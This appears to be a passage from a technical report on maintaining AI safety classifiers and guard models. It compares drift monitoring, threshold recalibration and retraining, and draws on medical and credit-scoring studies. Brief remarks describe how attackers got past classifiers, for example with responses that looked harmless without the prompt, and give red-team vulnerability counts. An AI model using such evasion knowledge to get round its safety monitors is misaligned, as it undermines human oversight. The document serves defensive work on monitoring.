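Monitoring without labels can do more if it uses the verifier's internal state. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) trains two small probes on a guard model's internal state, using examples labelled under the operator's policy. One probe estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. The system reverses a verdict when the estimated chance that it is wrong is above 50%.

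A monitor can also use the estimates. If they are calibrated, the average estimate over all "safe" verdicts equals the share of those verdicts that are wrong. If 9,000 items pass and the average is 0.4%, about 36 of them are harmful. The monitor counts suspicious verdicts of each type and raises an alarm when either count stays above its usual level. An alarm for "safe" verdicts suggests missed harm, and one for "unsafe" verdicts suggests over-blocking. A monitor of overall scores can't distinguish these two problems.

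Sandoval and Topcu tested this with Llama Guard 3 and ten categories of harm that the probes hadn't seen in training. In each run, the new category's share of traffic rose steadily from zero towards 30% over 19,000 items. All 100 runs raised an alarm, at a median share of 11.5%, by which point about 420 items from the new category had arrived. Ninety streams without any change produced 14 false alarms.

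A KS monitor on the guard's ordinary scores did nearly as well, detecting all 100 changes at a median share of 13.4% with no false alarms. Evidently the new categories changed the scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probes could detect harmful text that gets the same scores as benign text. Sandoval and Topcu note that errors can go undetected if they leave the counts unchanged. When they introduced several categories in succession, and the monitor treated each as normal after the repair, two of the five sequences ended with a category that raised no alarm.

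After an alarm, the operator labels recent items and refits the probes but leaves the guard model unchanged. Refitting the probes is a light form of retraining as this report uses the term, because the probes use more than the score. Sandoval and Topcu allowed four attempts with 300 labels each, plus another 300 labels to test the result. They accepted a repair if recall and over-blocking were each no more than five percentage points worse than before the change. By that standard, 79 of the 100 cases succeeded, with a median of 600 labels.

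The success rate probably overstates what refitting achieved. Recall improved in only 44 of the 79 accepted repairs, and the median gain was 1.4 points. In many cases the old probes may already have been good enough to pass. The test was also imprecise, with a standard error of three to seven points on recall, and all the changes were simulated.

A policy change can also be a reason to refit the probes, but no alarm will signal it, because the old probes still estimate errors under the old policy. Sandoval and Topcu added a rule that agreeing to help with a harmful request is a violation, even if the assistant's reply contains nothing harmful. On one dataset, two guards that had never learned this rule had about 12 percentage points lower recall on violations of it than on other violations. Probes trained on labels that included the rule raised recall to within 1.8 points of the guards' original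 level on other violations. On a second dataset, recall also rose, but a gap remained.

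## What retraining changes, and what it costs

When a verifier gives a new kind of harm the same scores as benign text, only a model that uses information beyond the score can catch it. Retraining can produce such a model, but it also changes the scores of items the old model handled well. The operator therefore has to set the threshold again and check that the verifier still catches every kind of harm it caught before.

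### Four forms of retraining

| Form | Errors it can remove | Labels and computing | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New last layer on frozen embeddings | Those between items that the embedding already separates | Fewest labels, very little computing | New threshold, recall by category |
| Second model that sees the item and the score | Predictable mistakes of the old verifier | Similar, plus some computing for every item | The two models together |
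| Fine-tuning on new examples | Those on text that the old embedding represents poorly | New and old examples, specialised chips | Also every category that worked before |
| Full retraining | Also those from wrong labels, an old policy or missing inputs | The whole training set, most computing | Everything, as for a new verifier |

To fit a new last layer, the operator keeps the network that turns text into an embedding and changes only the weights that turn the embedding into a score. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, the operator fits 4,097 values. A new last layer could separate chemistry homework from harmful requests if the embedding already represents the difference, but it can't teach the network a code that the embedding doesn't capture. In hate-speech detection, refitting the last layer saved more than recalibration did.

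A probe on a language model's activations works the same way. Anthropic's team trained one for *Constitutional Classifiers++* on about a quarter of its data and found that more data didn't help. When both classifiers' thresholds were set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public dataset, the probe stopped nearly as many recorded attacks as a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more benign scientific requests, so the two had equal false-positive rates only on the conversations used to set the thresholds.

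A second model can learn when the verifier's scores are wrong without changing the verifier. For example, it might learn that a score of 0.8 on a homework question is usually a false alarm. The operator can switch it off if it causes trouble, but has to refit it whenever the verifier changes. Anthropic's system uses a simpler combination, a weighted average of the logits from a probe and a fine-tuned classifier. The pair let fewer attacks through than either did alone. It also beat a pair of fine-tuned classifiers, whose errors were more alike. The team chose the weights on the same attacks it used for testing, which probably makes the result look a little better than it is, although equal weights did almost as well.

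Fine-tuning continues training the existing model and changes the embedding, so the model can learn to recognise a code or a new jailbreak. The new examples should include benign text that resembles the new harm, because a model trained only on harmful coded requests may learn to flag every coded message.

Full retraining starts over from a base model, often with a revised policy or a different input. One of Anthropic's older classifiers read only the response, and attackers got past it with responses that looked harmless without the prompt. Its replacement reads both the prompt and the response. Adding an input can reduce loss that no verifier could remove using the old input alone.

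### Why the old threshold stops working

Retraining can shift every score without changing the ranking. Suppose the operator adds newly labelled attacks to the training set, tripling the odds that an item in it is harmful. The model's estimated odds for each item then tend to triple too, so a score of 0.6 becomes 0.82. If the threshold stayed at 0.7, the example verifier would also flag the items that used to score 0.6, and its false alarms would rise from 200 to 600, while its AUC would stay the same.

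A new model can also rank items better and still flag more benign traffic at the old threshold. Here is a possible result of retraining the invented verifier:

| Mean score | Old: harmful | Old: benign | New: harmful | New: benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 8,600 | 5 | 7,800 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 600 | 5 | 1,300 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 400 | 6 | 400 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 150 | 12 | 230 |
| 0.95 | 120 | 50 | 172 | 70 |

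Retraining raises AUC from 0.961 to 0.976. But at a threshold of 0.7, false alarms rise from 200 to 300, and an operator who watched only user complaints might withdraw the new model. Raising the new model's threshold to 0.9 cuts false alarms to 70 and catches 172 harmful items, two more than the old model caught at 0.7. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the total loss falls from 500 with the old model to 350 with the new one at 0.9. Leaving the new model at 0.7 would reduce the loss only to 460.

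### Keeping the false-positive rate constant between releases

The problem is worse for a company that sells a verifier, because its customers choose their own thresholds. Cisco, which makes security software, gives the example of a customer who chooses a threshold that flags 1 in 1,000 benign requests. Retraining shouldn't silently change that rate to 1 in 200 or 1 in 20,000.

Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, describes Cisco's solution. Before each release, the developer scores a set of benign items with the new model and finds the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. A fitted map then converts each raw score to a fixed scale. For false-positive rates $f$ between 10% and 0.01%, the new score is

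$$s' = -0.2\,\log_{10} f - 0.1$$

A score of 0.3 on this scale always corresponds to a false-positive rate of 1%, and 0.5 to 0.1%. Suppose a customer of the invented verifier sets a threshold of 0.23, which allows a false-positive rate of about 2.2%. With the old model, this threshold flags the bands at 0.8 and 0.95. With the new model, it flags only the top band, because adding the band at 0.8 would raise the rate to 3.1%. The customer gets the better cutoff without changing the threshold setting.

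The map needs no harmful examples, but it needs many benign ones. To estimate a false-positive rate $f$ to within a fraction $r$ of its value, with about 95% confidence, Berlin's rule of thumb is

$$n \approx \frac{4}{r^2 f}$$

Measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% to within a quarter of its value takes 64,000 benign items. The developer can reuse these items to test each release, as long as they stay out of the training data and still resemble live traffic.

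Berlin tested the method on a credit-card fraud detector, using 59,706 benign transactions to fit the map and 139,315 others to check it. Targets of 1% and 0.1% gave actual false-alarm rates of 1.02% and 0.10%. A target of 0.01% gave 0.009%, but that figure is based on only 13 false alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.005% and 0.016%. The test used random splits of one dataset and a single model, so it shows that the map is accurate when benign traffic stays the same, but it doesn't compare two releases.

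Berlin treats recall as a separate check, in which the developer compares the old and new models at the same false-positive rate.

### Losses on categories that worked before

Retraining can raise overall recall while making the verifier miss items it used to catch. The retrained verifier catches 172 harmful items instead of 170. It may have gained two and lost none, or it may have gained all 30 that the old verifier missed and lost 28 others. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) uses the term "negative flips" for items that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. If the 28 lost items were all requests for help with weapons, most operators would reject the new verifier despite its better totals.

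*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports that a safety classifier's average F1 over seven datasets rose from 0.774 to 0.783 between the first and fifth rounds of its second training phase. Over the same rounds, F1 fell from 0.986 to 0.978 on personal information and from 0.303 to 0.287 on toxic text. The average peaked at 0.786 after the third round, then slipped over the last two. Because F1 depends on the threshold, some of these small losses may come from shifted scores rather than worse ranking.

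Neural networks lose old abilities because new examples change weights that the old categories also depend on. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) describes three kinds of remedy:

- penalising changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks
- mixing stored old examples into the new training data
- adding new weights for the new task

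Each method involves a compromise, because a model that preserves too much of what it learned before can't learn the new material. Mixing old examples into the new training data is probably the simplest for a safety team that has kept its labelled data, provided the labels still match the policy.

Developers can also block a release that performs worse than the current version. The document classifier in *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) retrains automatically, but a new version can't go live if F1 falls on any category marked as critical, or if its results fall on a fixed test set that never enters training. Such a rule is too strict for small samples. A new model exactly as good as the old one would do worse on about half the categories by chance, so with five critical categories it would pass only about 3% of the time. It helps to allow a small margin, and to set the new model's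 threshold, then run both models on the same items and read the negative flips (items that only the old model got right).

Some of the change between versions is due to chance. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes from 100 random starting points. Choosing the run with the best validation results instead of the median run lowered the weighted test error by 0.8 percentage points on average. An operator who retrains once may therefore get a worse model even with better data.

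### Refitting with too little data

A medical comparison shows that retraining can do worse than recalibration. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) fitted a model on 2,853 patients from 2007 to 2009 to predict death within a year of a lung transplant. They then simulated regular updates on 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015. Each update used only the data since the last one, and they tested the updated model on the patients who came next.

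| Strategy | Values fitted | Brier score, quarterly updates | AUC, quarterly | Brier score, updates every two years | AUC, every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.118 | 0.603 |
| Recalibrate, shift only | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.114 | 0.605 |
| Recalibrate, shift and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.114 | 0.605 |
| Refit | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.114 | 0.601 |

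Refitting every quarter worsened the ranking and left the Brier score no better than with no updates. An average quarter had 456 patients and 60 deaths, or four deaths for each parameter to fit. When Schnellinger and colleagues used the last two years of data for each quarterly update, refitting reached a Brier score of 0.113 and an AUC of 0.602. It matched recalibration on the Brier score but never beat it.

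Recalibration had an advantage here because much of the change was in the base rate, which fell from 17.8% to 13.2%, and a shift corrects that well. A shift can't reorder patients within a quarter, so the small changes in AUC come from pooling quarters with different shifts. The model also had little ranking ability to improve. Giving every patient the average risk of 13.2% would have scored about 0.115, barely worse than the best strategy.

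The result only partly applies to safety verifiers. The refitted model was trained from scratch each time, whereas a fine-tuned guard model starts from weights that already encode a great deal about language and harm, so it may need fewer examples than its size suggests. Unlike patients, attackers also change their inputs to get past the model. An operator with 60 new harmful examples should still be wary of refitting thousands of weights on them alone.

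### Recalibrating and retraining under drift

Network security is closer to the problem of new attacks. In *VX-One*, a single-author preprint from October, Santillana (2026) trained small neural networks to detect attacks in records of network traffic. The abstract reports that ECE rose from 4% to 40% under drift, but the two figures appear to come from different datasets. On the dataset with the 40% figure, ECE was at most 0.1% when training and test records came from a random split, and around 40% when the network was trained on earlier days and tested on later ones. Calibration collapsed in this way for all the trained methods that Santillana compared.

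Santillana then tested two repairs on two windows of traffic from a Friday. The first window contained attacks that flood a server with requests, which the network ranked well, with an AUC of 0.99. The second contained port scans, a kind of attack missing from the training data, and the AUC fell to 0.56.

For the port scans, Santillana fitted Platt scaling to labels from the first window. The reported calibration error fell only from 55.3% to 52.6%. Santillana calculated this error by comparing the share of records that the network flags at a threshold of 0.5 with the share that are attacks, and acknowledges that it isn't ordinary ECE. Attacks made up 55.5% of the window, so an error of 55.3% suggests that the network flagged almost none of them.

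Retraining on the first window's 138,000 labelled records did much more for the ranking of port scans, even though the window contained no scans.

| Passes over the new data | AUC on port scans | Lowest error rate any increasing map allows at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.560 | 26.0% |
| One | 0.800 | 19.6% |
| Two | 0.839 | 16.2% |
| Four | 0.760 | 21.2% |

Four passes did worse than two, probably because the network had begun to overfit the first window. The reported calibration error stayed at about 55% after retraining because the network now ranked most port scans above benign traffic but still scored nearly all of them below 0.5. An operator would have needed a new threshold or map to benefit from the retraining, and the error rates in the last column depend on labels from the port-scan window, which an operator wouldn't have when the attack began.

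Labels for the new attack helped far more. In a separate test on randomly split data, Santillana withheld each of seven kinds of attack from training, then added it back. Average AUC on the withheld kind rose from 0.783 to 0.969, and AUC on port scans rose from 0.426 to 0.991. An AUC below 0.5 means the network had ranked most port scans below benign traffic. Retraining also changed how well the network distinguished the known kinds of attack from each other. F1 on that task fell by 0.26 in one of the seven tests and rose by 0.26 in another, although results on this dataset also varied a lot between random starting points.

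This result is limited evidence about language-model verifiers, for three reasons. The network used 77 measurements of each connection and had no general knowledge to help it recognise an unfamiliar attack. Its operator received 138,000 labels at once, far more than a safety team could expect from human reviewers. Attacks made up more than half of the port-scan window, whereas harmful content makes up a few percent or less of the traffic most verifiers check.

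### Before-and-after figures from developers

Anthropic has reported large improvements in its production verifiers, but it usually changed the model and the threshold together. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first system refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, because the team had designed it and set its thresholds to stop as many attacks as possible. An improved version had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. For that version, the team added harmless topics to the written policy, varied the training data more, switched to a smaller model and reset the thresholds.

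The improved version also let fewer attacks through in a sample from the company's red-teaming programme, in which outsiders tried to break the system. Raising the threshold on the same model can't reduce both refusals and successful attacks, so the ranking must have improved, at least on that sample. However, the attackers had written their prompts to beat the first system, which made the test easier for its successor. It is also unclear from the figures how much of the fall from 44% came from the thresholds.

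*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four later systems. In this comparison, a serious vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Refusals in production | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads both | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
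| Two such classifiers in a cascade | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The team set the first two systems' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, yet one refused about twice as much production traffic as the other. The classifier that reads both sides had fewer refusals and fewer vulnerabilities per attempt, which again suggests a better model. But the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 226,000 attempts would uncover about four vulnerabilities on average, and would uncover two or fewer about one time in five by chance. The final system's single vulnerability is also compatible with the first system's rate. The attackers' rewards and the protected language model also changed, and vulnerabilities per attempt don't measure recall.

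Kramár and colleagues give error rates for one type of probe trained with and without very long prompts. They chose the threshold separately for each version.

| Error | Without long prompts | With long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed in long prompts | 87.9% | 1.3% |
| Benign long prompts flagged | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Attacks missed in multi-turn conversations | 35.9% | 29.3% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 3.3% |
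| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Retraining on long prompts greatly improved performance on them but doubled false alarms on ordinary short prompts. Training also cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the chips' memory. A redesigned probe trained only on short prompts avoided that expense and had nearly the same weighted error, 2.5% compared with 2.4%. The old probe flagged no benign long prompts, so a lower threshold for long prompts might have caught some of the missed attacks without retraining, though we can't tell how many from the error rates alone.

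None of these before-and-after comparisons separates the effect of the threshold from that of the model. Doing so would require measuring both versions' recall on the same labelled traffic at the same false-positive rate. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an experiment that comes closer. The team trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and measured their recall on jailbreaks under the same false-positive limits. Recall rose consistently with size and, at a fixed size, rose substantially with more training data. Those gains can't come from a looser threshold, but the team measured them on a constructed set of jailbreaks, not on successive releases in live traffic.

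## Choosing recalibration, retraining or both

Retraining can improve a verifier's ranking, which recalibration can't do, but it takes more labels and a new round of testing. An operator needs a way to tell whether the extra work is worthwhile. Hospitals face the same decision when a model that predicts death or disease loses accuracy, and medical statisticians have developed a formal test to help make it.

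### Closed testing

Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, designed the test for models that, like a simple probe, turn a weighted sum of their inputs into a probability. A hospital can keep such a model as it is or update it in one of three ways:

- fit a new intercept, which moves every logit by the same amount
- fit a new intercept and slope, which is Platt scaling
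- refit the model, which gives every input a new weight

A more flexible option always fits the labelled sample at least as well as a simpler one, even if it has only picked up noise. Closed testing therefore checks whether the fit has improved by more than chance would explain. It uses the likelihood-ratio statistic

$$\Lambda = 2\,\bigl(\ln L_{\text{refitted}} - \ln L_{\text{simpler}}\bigr)$$

where $L$ is the probability that a model gives to the labels that actually occurred. If the refitted model's extra parameters are useless, the statistic is on average about equal to the number of those parameters. A much higher value is evidence that some of them matter.

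The procedure compares the refitted model with each of three simpler options in turn, starting with the original model. It stops at the first comparison without a significant difference and picks that simpler option. If all three differences are significant, it picks the refitted model.

| Refitted model compared with | Extra parameters, for $p$ inputs | Choice if the difference isn't significant | Result for prostate cancer |
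|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | $p+1$ | No update | 326 (p < 0.001) |
| New intercept | $p$ | New intercept | 7.3 (p = 0.40) |
| New intercept and slope | $p-1$ | New intercept and slope | Not needed |

The last column is for a seven-input model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is indolent, meaning unlikely to do harm. Its developers used data from 409 hospital patients, 20% of whom had indolent cancer. Vergouwe and colleagues applied it to 278 men from a screening programme, 49% of whom had indolent cancer, and its predictions were far too low.

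The statistic for the original model was 326, whereas eight useless parameters would give about 8, so the model clearly needed an update. But once it had a new intercept, refitting improved the statistic by only 7.3, about what seven useless parameters would give. The procedure therefore changed only the intercept, which adds 2.58 to every logit and turns a prediction of 10% into 59%. The change in the base rate accounts for only about 1.4 of the 2.58, so something else about the patients must have changed too.

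Refitting would have been a mistake here. When Vergouwe and colleagues corrected for overfitting, the refitted model had the same AUC as the original, 0.75, and its predictions were too extreme for new patients. Testing each option separately against the original model wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because all three were significantly better.

### How the choice depends on the sample

With enough labels, almost any real difference becomes statistically significant, even if it is too small to be worth acting on. In a sample of 822 patients with brain injuries, closed testing selected refitting, although this raised AUC only from 0.84 to 0.85. In smaller samples of the same patients, it usually selected either a new intercept and slope or no update.

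Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, extended the procedure to models with more than two outcomes. They applied it to a model for early pregnancies that ultrasound can't locate, using data from 1,422 women at one hospital and 873 at another. The procedure selected refitting for both hospitals, although refitting improved the Brier score over recalibration only from 0.158 to 0.157 at one and from 0.267 to 0.266 at the other.

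The choice can also be unstable. Al-Farra, de Mol and colleagues (2021), in *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI*, used closed testing to update two models that predict death after a heart-valve procedure. For FRANCE-2, the test selected a new intercept when run on all 6,177 patients. On 1,000 random resamples of the same patients, however, it selected refitting 628 times and a new intercept only 339 times. The resampling itself may explain part of the disagreement, because each resample includes some patients more than once, which can make chance differences look real.

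Neither update stayed well calibrated for long. Al-Farra and colleagues fitted the chosen updates on patients from 2013 to 2016 and tested them on patients from 2017. Both models predicted that 4.6% of the 2017 patients would die, but only 3.2% did. When Schnellinger and colleagues updated their lung-transplant model repeatedly, closed testing never performed better than plain recalibration.

A hospital can also skip the formal test, try every option and keep the one whose predictions agree best with outcomes. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* (Ratna, Bhattacharya and McLernon, 2023) did this for two fertility models, using data on 91,035 women. One model needed refitting and the other only a new intercept and slope. The refitted model's AUC was 0.68 before refitting and 0.67 after. Refitting corrected its probabilities but didn't improve its ranking, so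 it would have been of little use to an operator who only needs a threshold.

### Using the test on a verifier

Closed testing could help an operator decide whether to refit a verifier's last layer, but the layer has so many parameters that the test needs a lot of data. Van Calster and colleagues recommend at least ten cases per coefficient in the rarest outcome category, and preferably 20. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, ten per coefficient means about 41,000 harmful examples. Penalising large changes to the weights reduces the number needed, but then the test's usual p-values don't apply. They also don't apply to fine-tuning a whole guard model.

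*A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2019) presents a test that avoids this restriction. It balances simplicity against accuracy and works for models without a fixed set of coefficients. *Comparison of Prediction Model Performance Updating Protocols* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) found that using the test mostly led to occasional recalibration. The resulting predictions were better calibrated than those from models that were refitted every year or never updated.

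The likelihood ratio can also test a suspected subgroup. In the invented verifier's labelled set, the operator could give coded requests and chemistry homework their own observed frequencies instead of the frequency for their whole band. This adds two parameters and gives a statistic of about 164. Two useless parameters would give a statistic above 6 only about 5% of the time, so the subgroups almost certainly differ, provided the operator suspected them before looking at these labels. But the statistic doesn't measure how much the operator would benefit from treating them differently, which depends on how serious each kind of error is.

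### A rule triggered by drift

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, propose a rule from credit scoring that also covers when to act. They tested it on 1.35 million loans with a model that predicts default from ten facts about the borrower and the loan. Each year, the lender measures how far the new loans' inputs differ from those of recent years, on a scale where 0 means no difference. Changes below about 0.03 count as small and those above about 0.05 as large. The lender also checks whether ECE has reached 9.4% or AUC has fallen to 0.566, and then consults the rule:

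| Change in the inputs | Neither has failed | Only calibration has failed | Only ranking has failed | Both have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Moderate | Do nothing | Recalibrate | Do nothing | Recalibrate |
| Large | Retrain | Retrain and recalibrate | Retrain and recalibrate | Retrain and recalibrate |

Rahman and Tabassum assume that recalibrating costs 1 unit, retraining 5 and doing both 6. They compare the rule with three fixed strategies from 2010 to 2018. In the results, "yearly change" is the sum of the average year-to-year changes in AUC and ECE.

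| Strategy | Average AUC | Average ECE | Average Brier score | Yearly change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 3.5% | 0.147 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6% | 0.145 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 2.5% | 0.140 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Drift rule | 0.641 | 3.2% | 0.143 | 0.029 | 12 |

The drift rule retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice. This gave about 60% of the AUC improvement from retraining every year, which suggests that one well-timed retraining can give much of the AUC gain of nine. Retraining every year was still better on AUC, ECE and the Brier score.

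The reported costs aren't quite comparable. One retraining and two recalibrations should cost 7 units, but the reported figure is 12. The extra 5 are probably for training the first model, which the figures for never updating and for yearly recalibration leave out. Including it would raise those figures to 5 and 14. Rahman and Tabassum also chose the rule's drift cut-offs with hindsight, using the same nine years on which they tested it.

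They value a small yearly change because a sudden shift in scores may force a lender to get its cut-offs approved again. This is a doubtful goal for a safety verifier, which can be steady by being equally bad every year. A version of their rule with one recalibration instead of two had a lower average ECE (2.6%), but they preferred the version with two (3.2%) because it was steadier. The 95% intervals for yearly change overlap widely between all four strategies, so the difference in steadiness may be due to chance.

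The rule has more serious gaps when applied to a verifier. A new policy that permits questions about picking locks doesn't change the inputs, so the rule would trigger no repair however badly calibration and ranking had failed. It also triggers no repair when the inputs change moderately and only the ranking fails, although only retraining could help. When the inputs change a lot, it triggers retraining even if the verifier handles the new traffic well.

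ECE is also a poor trigger. With its threshold at 0.7, the invented verifier has an ECE of 14.1%, over the limit of 9.4%, but recalibrating it wouldn't improve any of its decisions. An operator could avoid most of these problems by treating a change in the inputs only as a reason to collect labels, then choosing the repair based on the errors those labels reveal. The lender in this study already has labels every year because it needs them to calculate ECE and AUC.

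### Recalibrating first

A common rule of thumb is to recalibrate first and retrain only if a gap remains. The medical review *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* (2026) recommends that hospitals first adjust the intercept and slope when performance crosses preset limits, then move on to partial or full retraining if necessary. A systematic review, *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, finds that simple updates are often enough when the new data differ little from the old.

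*Learning from drops* (2026), a review of blood tests for cancer, recommends recalibrating a model when it still ranks patients well, and revising it more extensively when the relationship between the inputs and the outcome has changed.

Recalibrating first makes sense because it takes few labels and little time, and a strictly increasing map doesn't change the ranking. But this approach only works if the operator measures the remaining gap by missed harm and false alarms, not by ECE. In Shen's tests, Platt scaling nearly eliminated one model's ECE, but its confidence was no more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

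Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, object to recalibrating before anyone knows why the scores are wrong. They imagine a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital A built the model, and it is miscalibrated at Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists assess tumours differently. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's methods, the original model will soon work better there than a recalibrated one. If Hospital A's methods are the usual ones, the recalibrated model will also do worse than the original at most other hospitals.

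The prostate cancer model shows how useful it can be to know the cause of miscalibration. Swaminathan and colleagues explain that men who come to a clinic usually have a reason for coming, so they are more likely than screened men to have an aggressive cancer. A hospital that knows this can choose the right version of the model for its patients without collecting new data.

The same problem can arise with a verifier. Suppose new labellers misread the policy and mark ordinary questions about medication as harmful. Recalibrating to their labels would raise the scores of such questions, and the scores would be wrong again once someone corrected the labellers. If a software update cuts off the end of long prompts before the verifier receives them, the operator should repair the software. Swaminathan and colleagues acknowledge that finding the cause takes expertise and data that may not be available,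 but argue that even a partial explanation helps.

### A procedure for safety verifiers

None of these rules covers all three of thresholds, policy changes and new kinds of harm. The following procedure combines them with the measurements in earlier sections. It has not been tested as a whole.

1. Decide what the verifier must achieve, either as a maximum total cost or as a minimum recall at a given false-positive rate.
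2. Label a fresh sample of live traffic, including items that the verifier passed.
3. Check the labels, the policy and the software that feeds the verifier. Correct any fault there before changing the verifier.
4. Calculate the cost, or the recall and false-positive rate, at every threshold.
5. If the best threshold meets the requirement, use it. Recalibrate the scores as well if people or other software use them as probabilities.
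6. If no threshold meets the requirement, look for subgroups near the threshold and among the missed items. Test whether separate thresholds for them would be enough.
7. Retrain if the requirement is still out of reach, or if the expected saving is greater than the cost of retraining.
8. After retraining, set the threshold again on labelled items that the new model hasn't seen, and check recall for each kind of harm.

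In medicine, the reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* repeats an older recommendation that researchers measure a model's performance on new data before updating it.

An operator can usually see what recalibration could achieve by calculating the results at every threshold, without fitting a recalibration map. The exception is when the calibration curve falls at some point as the score rises. If more labels confirm the fall, the operator should also try histogram binning before retraining.

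Sampling error matters most when a result is close to the requirement. The interval for the invented verifier's recall starts at 79%, so the sample doesn't establish that recall meets a requirement of 80%. The operator can label more harmful items or accept the risk, but shouldn't retrain just because the estimate is imprecise.

The steps can overlap. Collecting training examples can take longer than any other step, so an operator who finds many missed items with very low scores can start collecting similar examples immediately.

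### Too many false alarms

In the original example, the threshold is 0.5 and a miss counts as ten false alarms. If the labels, policy and software are all in order, the operator should raise the threshold to 0.7 whatever they do next, because the change takes a few minutes and saves 300 units per 10,000 items.

A model that separated the coded requests and the chemistry homework from the other items in their bands would save another 185 units, and more if there are further subgroups. If the operator can recognise these two subgroups automatically, setting a separate threshold for each would give the same saving without retraining. Otherwise, the operator has to compare the saving with the cost of a new model.

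Suppose a false alarm costs the company \$0.10, and retraining costs \$50,000 including labels and testing. Retraining then costs as much as 500,000 false alarms. At a saving of 185 units per 10,000 items, the company recovers this after

$$\frac{500{,}000}{0.0185} \approx 27 \text{ million items}$$

A verifier that checks a million items a day would reach that point in 27 days. One that checks 10,000 a day would take more than seven years, and its traffic would almost certainly change before then. The retrained model in the earlier example saved 150 units rather than 185, which would raise the number of items needed to about 33 million.

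An operator has only a rough estimate of the saving from retraining, as the hate-speech experiments showed. If the estimated saving barely covers the cost of retraining, a cheap trial, such as refitting the last layer and testing it on held-out items, is a better next step than full retraining.

A fixed requirement can lead to a different decision. Suppose the verifier must catch at least 88% of harmful items with a false-positive rate of at most 3%. A threshold of 0.5 catches 90% but has a false-positive rate of 6.1%, while a threshold of 0.7 lowers that rate to 2.0% but catches only 85%. No single threshold meets both requirements, but using a separate one for each of the two subgroups would catch 88.5% with a false-positive rate of 0.9%. The operator therefore needs either separate thresholds or a better model, even if the saving alone wouldn't justify the expense.

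### A new kind of harm

Now suppose the threshold is already at 0.7, and 100 items of a new kind of harm arrive with every 10,000 ordinary ones. Twenty of the harmful items score around 0.8, and the other 80 score around 0.1, like most benign traffic.

| Threshold | False alarms | Misses before | Misses now | Cost before | Cost now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,200 | 10 | 90 | 1,300 | 2,100 |
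| 0.5 | 600 | 20 | 100 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 30 | 110 | 500 | 1,300 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 80 | 180 | 850 | 1,850 |
| Flag everything | 9,800 | 0 | 0 | 9,800 | 9,800 |

The best threshold is still 0.7, but the cost has risen from 500 to 1,300. Recall has fallen from 85% to 63%, and AUC from 0.96 to 0.82. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch ten more harmful items, none of the new kind, and add 400 false alarms.

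Recalibration doesn't help either. It would raise the score of the bottom band only to about 1%, far below the 9.1% at which flagging becomes worthwhile. ECE on these items would then be zero, but the verifier would still miss 80% of the new harm.

The drift rule would miss the problem. The new items make up only 1% of the traffic, so they can change the rule's measure of the inputs by at most about 0.01, and the rule does nothing below about 0.03. The labelled sample reveals the problem, as long as it includes passed items.

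If the operator can't recognise the new items by some simple feature, only retraining can reduce the misses. Refitting the last layer is a quick first test. If a layer refitted on a reasonable number of examples can't separate the new harm from benign text on held-out examples, the operator probably has to fine-tune the whole model or give it more input, such as earlier messages in the conversation.

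Catching all 80 items with no new false alarms would save 800 units. A more realistic model might catch 60 of them and add 40 false alarms, reducing the cost to 740. At the same prices, retraining would then pay for itself after about nine million items instead of 27 million.

### Protection while retraining runs

Retraining takes time, and the verifier keeps missing the new harm until the new model is ready. If the problem began with a new release of the verifier, the quickest fix is to go back to the old one. Otherwise, the operator can add a temporary filter for a feature the new items share, such as a phrase or an unusual format.

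Even a crude filter can be worthwhile. Suppose it matches 70 of the 80 missed items and 150 benign ones that the verifier would have passed. Blocking every match prevents 70 misses and adds 150 false alarms, which lowers the cost from 1,300 to 750.

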